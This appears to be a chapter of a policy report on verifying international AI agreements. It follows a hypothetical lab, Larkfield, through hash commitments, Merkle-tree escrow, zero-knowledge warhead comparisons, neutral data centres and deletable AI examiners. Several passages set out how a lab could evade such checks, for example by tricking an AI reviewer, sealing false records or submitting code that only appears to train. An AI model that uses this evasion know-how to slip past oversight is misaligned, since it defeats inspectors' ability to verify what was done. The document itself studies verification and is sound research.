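To check the declared purpose, someone has to examine the work itself. Scher suggests an AI reviewer that reads a laboratory's code and experiment logs and reports only whether they break the rules. For a declaration, it could report whether the code matches the declared category, so that no foreign official has to see the selector. Inspectors would need to know that the reviewer had received all the relevant code and that nobody had tricked it. Tricking is a serious concern because the people with a reason to do it would be experts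 in AI.

A false label is also harder to maintain once the method is in use. A 30 per cent saving is worth most on Larkfield's largest training run, which needs a data centre too big to hide easily. Scher proposes that inspectors review the code for training runs on monitored chips and look for undeclared methods. If they found token selectors in Larkfield's next large language model, they could ask why the company had invented them in a medical project. Larkfield would have had the method for months by then, but it could hardly use it at scale without risking discovery.

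Testing the finished model would be less helpful. In principle, a model that performs better than its compute should allow is a sign of an undeclared method, but researchers can't yet predict a model's abilities from its inputs well enough to detect a gain of 30 per cent.

Compute records would reveal some kinds of research better than others. A quarter of the innovations in Barnett's list took a negligible number of operations to develop, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be tested without long training runs. Some of them needed many chips for a short time, which might show up in the records, but the total compute would be tiny. The compute used for the other innovations grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the study's trends continue until 2028, the typical innovation will involve hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, which is much harder to conceal than eight.

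Both sets of figures come from successful experiments that researchers published. Failed attempts would add to the total and give inspectors more to find. But researchers who knew inspectors were watching could run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones earlier. AI agents could also do much of the thinking before any experiment began, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

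A laboratory can edit its own job logs, so inspectors would also want readings from meters and chips that it can't alter. Harack and colleagues expect developing such systems to take years of work and investment. Until then, inspectors would have to compare the logs with electricity bills, the data centre's customer records and what employees tell them. That would probably expose a large undeclared project at a known site, but it would not show what a small team had been working on unless the laboratory had fixed the contents of its technical file in advance, in a form that inspectors could later check.

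## Fixing the details in advance without handing them over

A laboratory can fix the contents of a file without showing it to anyone by depositing a cryptographic commitment, a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes the file. The laboratory could then give inspectors a general entry and keep the technical record on its own premises. If it later had to produce the record, inspectors could check it against the code to confirm that it hadn't been changed.

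Anthropic used commitments in this way in April 2026, when its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious security flaws in other people's software. More than 99 per cent of these flaws were still unrepaired, so Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, described several only in general terms. They also published 15 commitments to unpublished reports and attack programs, and promised to replace each commitment with the document itself within 135 days of reporting the flaw. Readers could then confirm that Anthropic already had the document in April.

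The descriptions may help an attacker, even though the commitments reveal nothing useful. According to one description, the flaw is in a widely used program for running virtual machines, written in a language designed to prevent memory errors. Few programs fit that description, so a capable attacker would know where to start looking. The wording of the public entry therefore matters just as much when the details are sealed.

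### Sealing a file

A commitment relies on a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short code called a hash. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different hash. With a good function, nobody knows a practical way to work back from the hash to the file, or to find two files with the same hash. Larkfield would use one as follows:

1. The researchers write the full record of the project, with the idea, the code, the settings and the results.
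2. They add a long random string, which they keep secret along with the record.
3. They run the record and the string through the hash function together and get a code of 64 letters and digits.
4. They deposit the code with the agency, which notes the date. The record stays at Larkfield.
5. If the agency later needs to see the record, Larkfield gives an inspector both the record and the string. The inspector runs them through the same function and compares the result with the deposited code.

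If the codes match, Larkfield had exactly this record on the day of the deposit, because changing even one setting since then would make the codes differ.

The random string stops a rival from guessing the sealed text. Suppose Larkfield filled in a standard form and sealed only the line "Share of tokens processed: 40 per cent". A rival who knew the form and obtained the code could hash the line with every whole percentage and find the match within 101 attempts. An idea in free prose is harder to guess because the wording has to be exactly right, but AI agents could generate many possible wordings. A computer that checks a million hashes a second would check a billion guesses in 17 minutes. If Larkfield adds a random string of 256 bits (ones and zeros), the rival has to try about 10⁷⁷ strings for each guess.

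Without the random string, short answers in fixed wording would be the entries most at risk. These entries also make declarations easiest to compare, so an agreement that used a standard form would have to make the string compulsory.

### Opening one record at a time

A tree of hashes lets Larkfield show one project without opening the rest, which it couldn't do if it sealed them all in a single file. With four sealed records, A, B, C and D, Larkfield hashes each record, then hashes the codes for A and B together, does the same for C and D, and finally hashes the two results into one top code. It deposits only the top code.

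To open C, Larkfield hands over record C with its random string, the code for D, and the joint code for A and B. The inspector computes the codes upwards from C and checks that the result matches the top code. The other three records stay closed. The method also works for large collections, since opening one record out of 1,024 takes only ten extra codes.

Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, designed such a tree for North Korea. The United States has asked North Korea for a complete list of its nuclear sites, but North Korea could fear that the list would be used to pick targets if the talks failed. In the design, North Korea would commit to the whole list at the start by handing over one code, then open the sites one by one as the talks progressed.

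The tree has a place for every point on a grid of the country, with points roughly a mile apart. Of these 151,200 places, perhaps 100 to 200 would contain a site, and the rest would contain a commitment to the statement that nothing is there. If the United States suspected a location, it could name the coordinates, and North Korea would have to show whether it had declared a site there. Inspectors could wait for the agreed date if it had, but would carry out a special inspection if it hadn't. North Korea would therefore risk exposure by leaving a site off the list.

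Philippe and colleagues also put one sealed layer inside another. The outer layer of a site's record gives the facility's type, coordinates and status, plus the hash of the inner layer. The inner layer gives the number of warheads and missiles and the amounts of uranium and plutonium. North Korea could open the outer layer and keep the inner one closed until just before an inspection. The outer layer also includes a random number from the inspectors, which proves that North Korea sealed the record after receiving that number.

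The same layers would suit the four levels of detail in an AI declaration, so Larkfield could seal its record once and open it in stages.

| Layer of the record | Who reads it, and when |
|---|---|
| Purpose, site and scale | The agency, as part of the declaration |
| Approach | The agency, if it makes a clarification request |
| Central idea | A few inspectors, if the approach doesn't settle the question |
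| Full recipe | A computer that both sides trust, to check the other layers |

The grid is harder to apply to AI research, because North Korea has a finite number of map squares, but nobody can list every possible research project and ask Larkfield to mark the ones it isn't doing. The nearest substitute would be a list of Larkfield's computers. If its 20,000 chips sit in 2,500 servers, a tree with one place for each server and each hour would have 21.9 million places a year. Each place would contain a commitment to the job that ran there, or to a statement that the server was idle. An inspector could name a server and an hour, and Larkfield would need 25 extra codes to open only that place.

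Fixed places also prevent a simple fraud. A laboratory that may deposit as many codes as it likes can seal two versions of a record, one for a medical project and one for a general-purpose model, and later open whichever suits it. If each server-hour has only one place in the tree, the laboratory has to commit to one version when it makes the deposit.

The North Korean escrow is a worked-out design that uses invented site data. It followed *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017), which proposed escrow as a way to encourage reluctant states to declare their warheads. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposed a "Warhead Passport" system for tracking warheads without revealing their secrets.

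The mathematics of hash functions is well tested, but a function can become less secure over time. After years of warnings, researchers produced two different PDF documents with the same hash under an older function, SHA-1. A laboratory able to do that could commit to one record and later reveal a different one. Philippe and colleagues suggest that each country choose a function it trusts and that the parties combine them, so that the commitment stays secure as long as one of the functions does. The parties could also renew old commitments if doubts arose.

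### Comparing warheads without measuring them

Opening a sealed record reveals its contents to the inspector. A zero-knowledge method avoids this by convincing the inspector that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Physicists have worked out a way to do this for nuclear warheads. Inspectors want to confirm that an object is a genuine warhead of the declared type, but the measurements that would confirm it would also reveal the warhead's design. Earlier proposals relied on an information barrier, a device that takes the secret measurement and displays only a pass or a fail. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston) objects that these devices complicate inspections and are hard to certify. The inspector has to believe that the device isn't programmed to pass everything, and the host has to believe that it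 isn't storing the measurement.

In their alternative, nobody records the secret. The host country provides the item to be tested and a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. A beam of neutrons passes through each item onto an array of detectors, which form bubbles when neutrons hit them. Beforehand, the host secretly loads the detectors with the negative of the image that a genuine warhead would produce. If every detector should end up with 5,000 bubbles, for example, the host preloads 3,800 where a genuine warhead would add 1,200. A genuine warhead therefore produces a uniform image, which contains no information about the design, while a fake leaves a visible pattern.

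The host could try to cheat by loading one array to match the genuine warhead and another to match a fake. To prevent this, the inspector chooses at random which array goes with which item, so a cheating host has an even chance of escaping detection in each round. According to a presentation by Glaser (2015), the inspector's confidence is 50 per cent after one round and reaches 95 per cent after five.

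*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) reported results from computer simulations in which the test item was missing part of its material. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reported an experiment with real neutrons and detectors, which confirmed that two objects, neither of them a warhead, were identical without revealing their shape or composition.

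This works because the question is narrow and there is a genuine object to compare against. Some questions about AI have the same form, such as whether a laboratory ran the code that a regulator had approved. The question of whether Larkfield's project belongs under "design of the model" does not, because there is no reference project to compare it with. Mathematical zero-knowledge proofs can cover a wider range of computations, but Harack and colleagues consider them far too computationally demanding to run at scale. They also doubt that such proofs could answer most of the questions an AI agreement would raise.

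### A data centre that neither side controls

Harack and colleagues instead propose that a computer trusted by both sides read the secret files. It would be in a neutral data centre, run by a third country or an international body, and both sides would inspect and guard it. Nothing could go in or out without both sides' agreement. Each side might also keep the right to wipe or destroy the computer's memory if it feared an attack.

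Larkfield's data centre would produce hash commitments to its code and experiment logs while the experiments ran, so the researchers couldn't invent a convincing history afterwards. When the agency selected an experiment, Larkfield would send the encrypted records to the neutral centre. A program there would recompute the hashes to confirm that these were the original records, examine them, report the result to both sides and delete everything. Larkfield could inspect the program first and refuse to run it. The agency could keep some test questions secret so Larkfield couldn't prepare for them.

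Even a yes-or-no answer can reveal a secret. Harack and colleagues point out that checking whether a laboratory uses a particular algorithm reveals something about the laboratory's methods to the other side. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out one possibility from a million. Larkfield can fairly safely answer "Does this code match the declared category?" because it has already declared the category, but answering "Does this code let some tokens skip a layer?" would reveal the central idea to whoever asked.

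Engineers are already working on parts of this system. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device that would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world and hash all the data passing through. An inspector would receive only the hashes and could later demand that the laboratory send the matching data to a secure facility. Simple optical splitters would let the laboratory see exactly what the inspector received, so neither side would have to trust the other's processors. The team expects a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months.

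The device would make it hard to get the results of a hidden experiment out, by removing places in the traffic where someone could conceal data, but it would not stop the experiment from running. It is a good defence against smuggling out a trained model, which can take up hundreds of gigabytes, but a weak one against smuggling out a discovery. A finding such as "the selector works" is a few bytes long, and a researcher can memorise it.

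*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) adds a way to check that declared work took place. Each side would rerun the work on computers it trusts, and the two would compare results under controlled conditions. The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot system on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the startup Lucid Computing runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes both its failures and its successes.

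These projects test whether a computer did the work its owner declared, not what the work was for. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that proving which version of a model is running looks feasible with current methods. That would help an auditor confirm that a company hasn't replaced a tested model, but the auditor would learn nothing about the company's next model.

Harack and colleagues think a crash programme could make a few key data centres verifiable in about a year, and that a more robust system covering more chips would take one to three years of intense effort. They are less sure about the neutral data centre their scheme depends on, which would hold the secrets of several powerful states at once. They know of no public solution to some of the resulting security problems.

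### A sealed record can still be false

A matching hash proves that a record is unchanged, but not that it is true. Carlini and colleagues note that their own hidden files "could be empty". Larkfield could hash an invented laboratory notebook or leave a project out of its records.

Opening records at random catches widespread lying fairly well. If 50 of Larkfield's 1,000 records are false and inspectors open 60, they have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one, but only a 6 per cent chance if a single record is false. A state that wanted to hide something would more likely have one secret project than 50, so inspectors would also need to choose records based on specific evidence, such as an unexplained use of chips. And if people read the 60 records, they learn about 60 projects, even if they find only one false record.

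Once inspectors have found the right record, they still have to test whether its contents are true. For a training run, they could do this by repeating a small part of it. Laboratories save snapshots of a model as it trains, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes how an inspector could pick two neighbouring snapshots at random and rerun the training between them to check that the first leads to the second. But a dishonest laboratory could submit code that only appears to train the model while loading numbers prepared earlier. The rerun would then reproduce the false record, so someone or something also has to examine the code.

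Sealing a record also doesn't give anyone an early warning. If Larkfield opens its file a year later, inspectors may discover that it ran a prohibited experiment, but too late to prevent it. Harack and colleagues suggest starting an agreement with long delays and shortening them as the parties gain confidence.

They also suggest a registry in which laboratories deposit a hash of each algorithm and publish the code after a few years, or sooner if they want to use the algorithm in a very large model. Publishing after a few years would do Larkfield little harm, since it expects to have its method to itself for only one year. Larkfield would find the rule for very large models much harder to accept, because it would have to reveal the method just when it was about to profit most from it.

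### The inspector who learns the idea

If a dispute depends on the central idea, someone may eventually have to read it. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with Pythagoras, who could not have revealed his theorem and then told his listeners to forget it unless they paid. An inspector would easily remember a central idea, though not thousands of lines of code. Managed access doesn't help much if the inspector needs to see exactly what the laboratory wants to cover.

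An agreement could restrict what inspectors say and what they do afterwards. Harack and colleagues describe human assessors who read sensitive files inside the neutral centre and send out only one bit for each judgement, compliant or not, perhaps by raising a flag that both sides can see from outside. The agreement might then ban the assessors from working for any government or leading AI company for several years. At the most extreme, they would live and work in isolation for years. Harack and colleagues think isolation would be unworkable in most cases, but might be worth reserving for a dispute that could otherwise end the agreement. They also suggest making better use of the assessors' time by giving them the most sensitive files first, then less sensitive ones while the restrictions last.

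Such restrictions need not last for life, as restrictions on someone who had learned a warhead design would, because a lead in AI methods is temporary. If Larkfield is right that its lead is one year, an 18-month restriction would outlast it.

The practical problems are recruitment and loyalty. Someone able to recognise an important advance in AI could probably earn far more at an AI company, and would give up that career just when their skills were most current. A ban on employment also would not stop an inspector from talking to their own government. Choosing inspectors from neutral countries would reduce that risk, though intelligence services could still approach them.

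Letting outsiders read secret code has some precedent. Harack and colleagues note that Microsoft and Huawei let governments examine their source code in tightly controlled rooms. But both companies wanted to sell products to those governments, so they had something to gain from being believed. Larkfield would be opening its files to a country whose companies it competes with.

Inspectors who worked permanently at the laboratory could address a different weakness, that of missing records. They might notice that six researchers had stopped coming to meetings, or that a team was much busier than its declared project could explain, neither of which a hash would reveal. But, like the embedded auditors in the MIRI draft, they could also pick up secrets in conversation, so the rules on outside contact would have to be very strict. Resident inspectors are therefore most useful where the parties worry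 more about hidden projects than about leaked ideas.

### Examiners whose memory can be erased

An AI examiner like the one Scher suggests could read a laboratory's whole record, answer the agreed question and then be deleted. Stephenson and colleagues propose something similar for selling inventions. The inventor and the buyer each send an AI agent into a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer designed so that even the computer's owner can't see what happens inside. The agents examine the invention and negotiate. If they fail to agree, the system deletes the invention and the conversation.

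*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) points out that people cannot prove they have forgotten something. Software can't prove it alone either, since it might have kept a hidden copy, so the guarantee has to come from the hardware. One way to provide it is to fill a computer's entire memory with random data, leaving no room for anything else, and then demand the data back to check that all of it was stored. Amodo lists memory wipes among the components it is developing.

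Current secure hardware is imperfect. Schlegel and Sun cite attacks that recovered secrets from it by observing how long operations took or which parts of the memory a program used. Stephenson and colleagues therefore set a limit on how valuable a secret it can safely hold. They divide the secret among several hardware providers, so that *k* of them would have to conspire to steal it. If each provider has a probability *p* of being caught and faces a penalty *C*, the conspiracy doesn't pay as long as the secret's value *v* satisfies

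*v* ≤ *kC* × (1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ) / (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With a 50% chance of being caught and a penalty of $10 million, a single provider could safely protect a secret worth up to $10 million. If three providers had to conspire, the limit would rise to $210 million, enough for one of Amodei's "$100 million secrets". The calculation is much less reassuring when the thief is a government, because a state that wants a military lead may not care about a $10 million penalty and may be able to order the providers in its territory to cooperate.

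The other difficulty is deciding what to ask. An ordinary program can check only for things its programmers thought of, so one that looks for known ways of saving compute could miss Larkfield's selector. An AI examiner could answer a broader question, such as whether a project would dramatically reduce the compute needed for training. But the parties would still have to agree beforehand on the form of the answer. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a version of Cankaya's system in which the secure computer releases its findings only in a format fixed in advance.

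If the examiner answers "uncertain", the agency will want to know why, and the explanation may reveal the idea. METR had the same problem at Anthropic, where the company removed much of the evidence behind its conclusions. To get a better answer without an explanation, Harack and colleagues suggest training small models with the secret algorithm on known data and measuring how their performance improves with size. That would work for many methods, but it could badly underestimate one like the Transformer, whose advantage Gundlach and colleagues found to grow with compute.

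If evidence of a violation turns up later, an examiner that no longer exists can't be questioned about its answer. But Larkfield would still have the sealed record, and the deposited hash would show whether it had been changed. The agency could have a better examiner read the record again and answer new questions. Harack and colleagues suggest that an agreement could require laboratories to accept such future tests. A laboratory that sealed a false record would then risk being caught by a better examiner for as long as the agreement lasted.
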